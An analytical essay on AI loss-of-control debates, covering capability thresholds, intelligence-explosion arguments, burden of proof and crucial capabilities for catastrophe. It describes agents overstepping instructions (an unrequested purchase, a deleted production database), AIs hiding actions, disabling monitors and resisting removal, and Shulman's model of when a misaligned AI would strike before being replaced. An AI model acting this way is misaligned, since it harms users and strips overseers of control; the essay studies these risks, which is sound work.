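# Whether a misaligned AI would have to be superhuman to cause a catastrophe, and who bears the burden of proof

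## What is in dispute when people argue about AI escaping human control?

In the debate about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems, or the outcomes that depend on them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry early in the history of computing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers now have to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

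People who argue about AI escaping human control are often disputing two separate questions. The first is how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe that nobody who built or used it wanted. Many warnings describe a machine that outthinks every institution on Earth, and many critics reject the warnings because they do not believe in such a machine, which leaves open what a more ordinary system could do. The second question is whether those who warn of the danger must show that it is real, or developers must show that their systems are safe. Answering one question does not settle the other. For example, someone can believe that only a vastly superhuman AI would be dangerous and still want developers to prove that they are not building one.

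### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment slightly more broadly, as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. It describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

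Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for loss of control to occur: the AI has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and its deployment gives it access and opportunity. They report that experts disagree about the exact level of capability required. Uuk and colleagues stress that alignment and control are separate properties. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people may also keep a misaligned one under control if their safeguards are good enough, much as a bank keeps control of its money without trusting every cashier.

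Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active kind, which most research concerns, AI systems work against human control, for instance by concealing what they do or disabling the software that monitors them. In the passive kind, people give up control by relying on AI systems. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes passive loss of control to decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee, or to have a reason to try overseeing. The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines a company whose AI system officially only advises the managers, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by going against it. If the system also had aims of its own, the company would have both kinds of problem, and outsiders might find it hard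 to tell which came first.

Then there is the matter of degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, sort cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They arrive at three degrees:

- Deviation is a small harm that people can easily contain. A user told OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks online, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it went ahead and bought the goods. In another case a coding system wiped a production database although its instructions were to change nothing.
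- Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can stop in the end, perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and staff pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. An ordinary hospital computer failure gives a faint idea of it.
- Strict loss of control is total and permanent. Everyday life has no example to offer, since the case that Stix and colleagues have in mind is human extinction, after which nobody is left to pull anything offline.

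Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They separate it from bounded loss of control at about 1.4 billion dollars of damage, a threshold adapted from a United States government assessment of national risks, and they separate bounded from strict at existential catastrophe. They base the lower threshold on how researchers use the term. From 130 works they extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. Eight of these were bounded, four were strict, and none were deviation. They admit that the estimates are rough, and they use the same estimate for severity and persistence, so the two cannot vary independently on their graph. The three degrees are still useful without the graph.

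Some definitions of loss of control settle the question about capability before anyone has looked at evidence. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers tie loss of control explicitly to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Under the first definition, no lesser system can cause loss of control, whatever it destroys. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. It also treats control as relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a department can lose control of its budget while the company stays in charge. On this account, AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and the potential for that has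 existed for a long time, but it does not follow that such systems could kill millions.

### How much harm, and more capable than whom?

A catastrophe, at the threshold Sotala uses, is serious harm on a global scale with ten million deaths or more. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, which could happen with everybody still alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on responding to such events once they begin, notes that even if people can never regain control, the outcome could be a lasting marginalisation of humanity rather than extinction. If an AI system caused a pandemic that killed fifty million people before doctors and governments ended it, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Stix and colleagues would call it *bounded*, a word that is easy to misread as "tolerable".

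Capability is harder to pin down. "More capable than humans" can mean at least four things, depending on whom one puts on the other side of the comparison:

- one person, say a competent programmer or accountant;
- the best expert in the field;
- a firm or a state, in which thousands of people divide the work, check one another's results and command money, equipment and legal authority;
- all of humanity together, with every laboratory, army and computer it owns, other AI systems included.

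Whether a system is "superhuman" depends on whom it is compared with. No single person could match a program that translated tolerably between a hundred languages. The best translator of Portuguese would still translate Portuguese better than the program, and an agency employing a hundred such translators would do better in every language, though more slowly. The range of tasks matters as well. Wikipedia's article on superintelligence mentions Fritz, a program that plays chess much better than people do but is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.

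Human-level AI is AI that does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, whatever its speed or number of copies. A million copies of a competent clerk would therefore still be human-level AI, although together they might match a government ministry. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people, and than organised groups of them, in nearly every field that matters. Well-known definitions are vaguer about groups. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary, wrote of an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) describes a system that can significantly outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks, which could mean each human individually or all humans working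 together. A system might meet the first standard long before the second. Bostrom also allowed for a superintelligence made of modest parts. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his definition as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.

None of these terms measures power. Bostrom's term for that is "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. How much ability this takes depends on the opposition. Another entry on the same forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, says that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since an AI system that wrecked civilisation and was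 destroyed along with it would not have dominated the world. Sotala therefore uses a lower threshold, "major strategic advantage", and the concept of "crucial capabilities", single abilities that could let an otherwise ordinary system do catastrophic harm.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for a result if it guarantees the result, and necessary if the result cannot happen without it. Heavy snow is sufficient to close a certain mountain road, but not necessary, because a landslide would also close it. So the road may close this winter even if no snow falls.

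Much of the dispute about capability concerns an argument that Sotala reduces to two steps, that an AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) traces one such route in detail, through a decisive strategic advantage to a major global catastrophe, and leaves open the possibility that other AI scenarios could do great harm. If both steps are correct, superintelligence is sufficient for catastrophe as far as capability goes, though the system would still need the propensity and the opportunity that Bengio and colleagues list. But the argument doesn't establish whether weaker systems could also cause a catastrophe. A critic who shows that superintelligence will never exist has therefore defeated this argument, but to show that the world is safe, the critic must also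 show that no weaker system could cause a catastrophe. That further claim may well be true, but both it and its denial need their own defence.

Probabilities make the gap easier to see. Let $C$ be a catastrophe from misaligned AI by some date and $S$ the existence of superintelligence by then. Then

$$P(C) = P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S).$$

Claiming that catastrophe requires superintelligence means setting $P(C \mid \neg S)$, the chance of catastrophe without superintelligence, to zero. In an invented example, if superintelligence has a 5% chance of existing and would cause catastrophe half the time, it adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe without superintelligence is 2%, that possibility adds another 1.9 points, but if the chance is 0.01%, it adds only about 0.01 points. A low $P(S)$ therefore makes the total risk low only if $P(C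 \mid \neg S)$ is also low, and that has to be argued separately.

Sotala argues that an AI might not have to be superhuman to cause a catastrophe, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only human intelligence. This shows that human intelligence can be enough to do enormous damage when someone already controls the weapons, but not that an AI of similar ability could get into that position. A president has the launch codes mostly because of a constitution, an election and an army that obeys, and much less because of intelligence.

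### Two kinds of burden

In an argument, the burden of proof is the duty to give evidence for a claim before others need to believe it. It can fall on people who claim that AI is safe as well as on those who claim that it is dangerous.

A burden in decision is the duty to justify an action or restriction before it goes ahead, while the facts are uncertain. It might fall on a company that wants to release a system, or on a government that wants to forbid the release. Who should bear it depends partly on the evidence and partly on how bad a mistake in either direction would be.

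People can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025, and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. They recommend sustained investment in better tests, and advise against both dismissal and short-term alarm. Three of the six researchers, Uuk, Koivula and Rokas Gipiškis, list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. The institute's statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. The two positions are consistent because the study grades what researchers have shown so far, while the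 statement places the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence. An opponent of the prohibition can accept the same grade and argue that such weak evidence does not justify a ban.

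## Why do these arguments so often assume superhuman AI, and is the assumption justified?

People who invoke superhuman AI when arguing about danger may be making any of three claims. Some claim only that it would be sufficient for catastrophe, because an AI system that capable could win if it worked against people. Others forecast that such systems will exist, perhaps soon. Still others describe a worst case that a prudent society would prepare for, whether or not it is likely. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, so each needs its own defence. The forecast depends almost entirely on how fast AI research is moving, which has no bearing on whether a vastly superior AI would win a conflict. Preparing for the worst case is justified if its probability is too large to ignore and there is some reason to think that preparation would help.

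Arguments for existential catastrophe often assume superhuman AI partly because the assumption makes the case easier to argue. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes three difficulties that arise without a rapid climb to superintelligence. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it is harder to show that a single system would end up dominating the world. If AI systems lack what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", proponents must explain in detail how hacking, money and social influence could lead to the end of humanity. And if the danger is distant, safety work done now may not fit the systems that eventually arrive, much as safety methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might be useless for today's systems. Assuming that superintelligence will arrive soon and fast removes all three difficulties, but that is not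 evidence that it will.

### If an AI were that capable, could it win?

An article by AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses two comparisons to argue that superhuman intelligence would be enough to defeat humanity. Humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, although chimpanzees are stronger, and humans would still win if the chimpanzees matched them in number and banded together. Similarly, someone playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can predict that Carlsen will win without predicting any of his moves (anyone who could reliably predict them would play as well as he does). So people's inability to describe how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is not evidence that it couldn't.

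That last step seems right, and critics are wrong to demand an exact plan of attack. But we are confident in Carlsen because he has a long record of games and both players start with the same pieces. If he starts without his queen and both rooks, a decent club player will probably beat him. A misaligned AI would start with no army and no legal standing, on computers that other people own and can switch off. Whether it could win depends on how large a disadvantage its skill could overcome, and we can't estimate that from the chess comparison.

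AISafety.info adds that the argument works only where there is a large and complex space of strategies to search. At noughts and crosses, for example, Carlsen can do no better than draw against an attentive child. The article argues that the real world is complex enough, citing financial markets, persuasion, hacking, self-copying and engineered pathogens. The world as a whole is surely complex, but it also contains some simple obstacles that intelligence doesn't remove, such as the time a virus takes to grow in a dish, which is the same for a genius as for a student.

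The chimpanzee comparison has a different weakness, in that it illustrates the power of a cooperating species more than that of a clever individual. One unarmed human in a forest would do badly against a troop of chimpanzees. People dominate other apes through language, tools and organisation that they accumulated over thousands of years. An AI may still have a similar advantage, because it would get much of that accumulated knowledge from its training data and might cooperate with copies of itself. However, people build AI systems and can try to inspect their plans or cut off their electricity, whereas chimpanzees have no comparable control over people.

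These arguments also depend partly on how superintelligence is defined. If it means a system that outdoes organised groups of people in fields including strategy, persuasion and weapons design, then such a system could, almost by definition, win if given reasonable opportunities. Sceptics lose little by granting this, because a more demanding definition makes it easier to believe that the system would win but harder to show that it will ever exist.

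### The forecast, from Good to Bostrom

In the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that superhuman AI will exist. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His definition compares the machine with one person at a time rather than with everyone who designs machines.

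In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into an argument with explicit premises. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini set out and assess it in *Artificial Intelligence*. The premises are that human-level AI will arrive before long, that "AI+", which surpasses most humans, will follow soon afterwards, and that "AI++", which is far beyond the human level, will follow soon after that. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, shortages of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to continue. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that if evolution, a blind process, could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. AI+ follows if they do so by an extendible method, one that yields more intelligent systems when developers improve it. The step to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence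 always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

Chalmers supported the thesis mainly with one example. He suggested that the gap in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Bales and colleagues defend the thesis in part. They argue that it only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI++, and that a step may take years of trial and error by human engineers. But they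 also doubt that anyone can measure intelligence in the way the thesis requires, since "10% more intelligent" has no meaning if people can only rank minds, as they rank novels.

Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), relates two quantities:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI, so optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence $I$. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which can be slow (at 2% a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years). To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, so that progress becomes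 easier as the system improves. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom argued for falling recalcitrance by appealing to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had produced doublings at about that pace. Thorstad cites economic research showing that the effort was far from constant. Each doubling needed eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad is right about the history, and it removes the support for Bostrom's equation, but it weakens the idea of an intelligence explosion less.

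### When does feedback turn into an explosion?

Economists have a version of the argument that does not require anyone to measure intelligence. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $R$ the total research done so far, and suppose that each doubling of $R$ yields $r$ doublings of $A$, so that $A = R^r$. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, so that research accumulates at a rate proportional to $A$. In suitable units the growth rate of $A$ is then

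$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,A^{\,1-1/r}.$$

When $r$ exceeds 1, growth speeds up as software improves. When $r$ is below 1, it slows. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, which is 0.71 times at $r=2$, 1 at $r=1$, and 2 at $r=0.5$. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) take a little over a year at $r=2$, nearly two years at $r=1$, and more than eleven years at $r=0.5$. The feedback loop is the same in all three cases. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

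The outcome therefore depends on $r$. The fullest recent discussion is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper uses estimates of $r$ from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If AI did all the research, $r$ stayed at that level and nothing else slowed the work, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

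These estimates are very uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, so in those subfields the data are consistent with progress either accelerating or fizzling out. The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers at any one time more than doubles the rate of progress, even though Chan and colleagues say that extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. But if doubling the researchers exactly doubles the rate, and $r$ stays the same, the tenfold acceleration still takes only about 23 months instead of 17.

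A more serious worry, which they raise themselves, is that the estimates come from years when computing hardware was also growing quickly. Some of the apparent return to research may have come from hardware, and $r$ would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a system's initial training, and including them would raise $r$.

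### Thorstad's growth objections

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, not the broader claim that AI will be dangerous. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant human-level AI for the sake of argument, but he holds that the claim of such growth beyond that level is extraordinary and therefore needs extraordinary evidence.

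Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad says that using AI systems as researchers would not help, because the shortage is of easily found ideas, not of researchers.

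Defenders accept the fishing story but deny that it settles the question. In a comment under *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them points out that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of the next discovery, so progress can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last. The number $r$ already includes this rising difficulty. In Thorstad's own example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years. Research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, so $r$ was about 5. That is far above the threshold of 1, in an industry that economists cite as a leading example of ideas getting harder to find. This figure somewhat overstates the defenders' case, because the economists counted spending on equipment as well as on people, and because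 transistor counts don't measure intelligence. Even so, falling research productivity does not imply that $r$ is below 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds that automation can offset diminishing returns through a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research.

Bottlenecks are harder to overcome. If a process has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process runs ten times as fast, which is a large gain but a one-time one. Chan and colleagues list several candidates for the slow step. Large training runs can take three months or more. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028, although systems that write code or do mathematics can learn from checking their own attempts. Researchers also have to test new ideas by running experiments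 on computers. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if these experiments need computing power in proportion to the size of AI systems, but nobody has established whether they do. The defenders have a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle make up for the tasks that resist automation, but they have no measurements of which tasks those are.

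The next objection concerns physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions. A sceptical essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues more generally that virtually all real processes reach a steady state. It also notes, correctly, that programs have been writing programs since the days of Fortran, but Fortran compilers did not propose improvements to their own design. Defenders reply that an explosion driven by software would run on existing chips, and that a limit could exist and still be far away. Chan and colleagues agree that $r$ must eventually fall below 1, but say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

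Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

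This objection depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, for example, every 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's expected score, relative to the weaker player's, by ten. A program whose rating rises at a steady rate therefore has an exponentially growing advantage over any fixed opponent. Thorstad asks defenders for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, but they could answer that they don't need one. In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the strength of the feedback loop is the same on any scale of capability, because it depends only on the effect of better software on the next round of research. The objection still counts against anyone who infers "a thousand times more intelligent" from "a thousand times more efficient", as people in this debate often do.

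Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long the growth must last. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that closely fitted the growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026. A commenter under the digest asks why an intelligence explosion would need to last more than a few days if humans are no longer the smartest agents at the end of it. Thorstad replies that a short burst of growth would be impressive, as population growth was, but hardly a break in history. They are answering different questions. If a burst ended with AI somewhat better than the best human experts, Thorstad would be right about the singularity, but that AI would still exist, and we can learn little about it from his objections or the chess analogy.

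### What the evidence of 2026 adds

AI systems now do a large part of the work at the companies that build them, according to the companies' own figures, which Chan and colleagues collect. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic describes its model Claude as leading this work.

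That is a striking rise in five months, but the share of work AI does doesn't directly show how much it speeds up research. If research were a series of equal steps, and AI did 26% of them instantly and changed nothing else, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the remaining steps, so the real effect may be larger. Cunningham and colleagues list several attempts to measure it. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the gain at roughly 4 times. Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026. Self-reports are unreliable, and lines of code are a poor measure of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the size of these gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend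 is clear.

They then ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, they estimate, a one-point rise in the score would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents (systems that write and run programs with little supervision), the figure has been around 9%. So the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

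They call this calculation very rough. It sets the return to research, the $r$ of the simple model, at 1. With Ho and Whitfill's central values instead, the 15% threshold drops to about 13% at $r=1.2$ and about 8% at $r=1.9$. Today's loop would be too weak over most of that range and just strong enough at the top of it. This comparison is loose because the two groups count research inputs differently. The calculation is too rough to prove either that nothing is happening or that an explosion is about to begin.

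The two papers are mostly compatible. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of today's partial automation. The larger group accepts that the threshold has not been reached and expects newer systems to be approaching it. The 26% figure does not count against Thorstad, who had already granted human-level AI. To refute him, someone would need to measure $r$ with hardware held fixed, or observe acceleration that continues as the easy improvements run out.

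The speed of progress alone also won't be enough to tell whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of its own training and then stalls. For example, software that runs at 50% efficiency can double its efficiency only once.

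They also separate narrow from broad capabilities. AI might improve quickly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results in seconds, and much more slowly at tasks where feedback is slow or messy. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about biology, which may depend on real experiments. An intelligence explosion of this kind would produce superhuman AI researchers but not the all-round superintelligence that the sufficiency argument describes. Even in AI research, current systems have a mixed record. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference, while OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

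Forecasts differ less about automation than about what would follow it. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without any human involvement by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". But full automation need not lead to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues identify Good's "unquestionably" as the mistake, because even if machines took over research entirely, each improvement could require more research than the previous one made possible. The evidence of 2026 makes an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but it is not strong enough to make superintelligence a premise that a reasonable critic has to accept.

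### Superintelligence as a worst case

Many people who use the assumption do not claim that much. Bales and colleagues describe theorists who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but still want to understand and reduce the risk, because even a small chance of disaster deserves attention. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that an intelligence explosion is uncertain, but the stakes are high and events would move too fast for normal policymaking, so governments should prepare in advance and act on those preparations as evidence comes in. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the European Union's AI Act both highlight AI that develops better AI as a key concern. Official concern is not evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen, but it does not have to be likely to be considered as a worst case.

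Most of Thorstad's objections do not undermine this use of the assumption. He argues that the hypothesis deserves low confidence, but that is compatible with preparing for an explosion, especially where preparing takes little effort. Several of the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend would be useful even if no explosion happened. For instance, they suggest that companies report how much of their research AI carries out and what limits its speed. These data could show whether the sceptics are right.

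A worst case has to be specified, though. Engineers design a bridge for a flood of a stated height, because no bridge would survive an unlimited flood. If planners imagine an AI that can defeat any safeguard, then every safeguard looks equally useless, and the exercise cannot help them decide whether to spend money on isolated networks, monitoring or better locks. They have to specify which abilities the system has, how quickly it acquired them and what it can access. The most extreme case also may not include all the milder ones. For example, an alarm designed to detect a sudden leap in capability at one laboratory would not go off if thousands of companies gradually handed their decisions to quite ordinary systems.

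## What is the least capable AI that could cause a catastrophe?

Preparing for AI short of superintelligence requires knowing how much ability a catastrophe takes. In 2018, Kaj Sotala argued that people worry about superintelligence because, by assumption, it would have every ability needed to take over the world. It would also have many that a takeover doesn't require, such as composing sonnets or judging wine. Sotala asks us to consider a system with only the takeover abilities. It would not count as a superintelligence, and people might even think it rather stupid, but it would be just as able to take over.

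He calls the abilities that matter crucial capabilities. He discusses three (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) and expects there are others, including some that nobody has thought of yet. An AI would only need to be superior in the dimensions of intelligence that let it do harm. This holds even if critics are right that intelligence has many dimensions and that there is no need to worry about a machine that is superior in all of them.

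The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how far below superintelligence the danger begins. Nobody knows which abilities a takeover requires. If skill at manipulation were enough, a fairly narrow system could take over. But if a takeover also required military planning, engineering and the management of an economy, all at a higher level than large organisations reach, the system Sotala describes would differ from a superintelligence only in lacking skills irrelevant to a takeover, such as writing poetry. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible would then have nearly as much reason to doubt that this system is.

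An AI wouldn't need to control the world to kill ten million people, about one person in 800. It would need what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, meaning enough technology and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. In the full chapter behind his summary, which appeared in Polish translation as Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, he grants that researchers had a good reason to concentrate on world domination. If people could cope with an AI capable of that, they could most likely cope with a weaker one too. But concentrating on domination makes safety work look pointless to anyone who thinks domination extremely unlikely. It may also favour defences that would prevent domination but not a catastrophe. For example, nuclear submarines hidden at sea might stop any AI from ruling the world, but they would do nothing against an epidemic.

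### Defences and access

The level at which a crucial capability becomes dangerous depends on what the rest of the world can do about it. Suppose each person with a disease would infect two others on average if nobody took precautions. Precautions that prevent 60% of infections bring that number down to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. If each person would infect three others, the same precautions bring the number down only to 1.2, and the outbreak keeps growing. An AI system that could cause only the first outbreak would do limited harm in a country with these precautions, but might do enormous harm in a country without them.

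A system can therefore become more dangerous without any change to its software, for instance if a government closes its disease-monitoring service. It can also become less dangerous as defences improve, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Testers who examine only the system can learn what it can do, but not whether that is enough to cause a catastrophe. Sotala doesn't propose a level for any of his three capabilities, and any level he proposed would soon be out of date because defences keep changing.

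Access matters as much as defences. In Sotala's example, the person in charge of a nuclear arsenal needs only ordinary intelligence to cause a catastrophe, because other people have supplied the weapons and the authority. The more access people give an AI system, the less ability it needs. At the extreme, a crude program with direct control of nuclear missiles could cause a catastrophe through a simple fault. If "least capable" refers to ability alone, the answer is a program like this one, and the obvious remedy is to withhold that access.

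Sotala lists several reasons why people might release an AI system or give it power: profit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, a moral belief that the system ought to be free, confidence that it is safe, and desperation, as when someone close to death hopes the system can save them. Profit or competitive pressure and confidence in the system's safety seem the most likely, because people already give software control over valuable things when it saves money and has worked well so far. That makes it plausible that AI systems will run large companies, but it is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, where governments have strong reasons to keep a person in charge. Whether an AI of modest ability could cause a catastrophe often depends on which of these decisions people make, and we can't predict that by studying the AI.

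### When would a misaligned AI act?

People who imagine a takeover usually assume that the AI would cooperate until it was strong enough to win. If so, weak systems would be safe for the time being, even if their aims were bad. Sotala argues that this isn't always right. He uses a simple model by Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, in which a rational system acts against people if

$$P \cdot U_{\text{success}} + (1-P)\cdot U_{\text{failure}} > U_{\text{cooperation}}$$

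Here $P$ is the system's own estimate of its chance of success, and each $U$ is how well it expects its aims to fare in the corresponding case. The inequality can hold even when $P$ is low. A system will accept a small chance of success if it expects little from cooperation and failure would leave it only slightly worse off.

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of success if it acts now, and would have a 40% chance if it waited until it was more capable. But there is a 90% chance that by then its developers will have replaced it or a rival AI will have acted first. Waiting therefore gives it only a 4% chance of success (10% of 40%). If it cares only about success, it will act now, even though it will probably fail.

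The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the chance of replacement were below 87.5%, waiting would be better, and at 50% waiting would be worth 20%, four times as much as acting. The example also assumes that replacement leaves the system with nothing. If its successor would achieve even 2% of what the first system wanted, waiting would be worth 5.8% and the system would wait. The argument therefore applies best to an AI with unusual aims that it doesn't expect anyone else to pursue. Sotala gives such aims as a reason for a threatened system to strike back.

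A third option is to keep cooperating indefinitely. An AI with modest aims might get most of what it wants by doing its job, in which case a 5% gamble makes no sense. Sotala lists easily satisfied aims, and aims that give weight to people now alive, among the factors that make an attack less likely. An AI that cared about those people would have to avoid killing them, so it would need subtler methods and probably more skill. An AI's aims therefore affect both whether it is hostile and how capable it has to be before hostile action is worthwhile.

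Failed attempts could still kill many people. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems that are not enormously capable. Each system judges that some rival may be stronger, so it acts early despite poor odds. People eventually contain all of them, but only after some have done catastrophic damage. Sotala points out that such a disaster would also weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so people would be less able to deal with the next system that went wrong.

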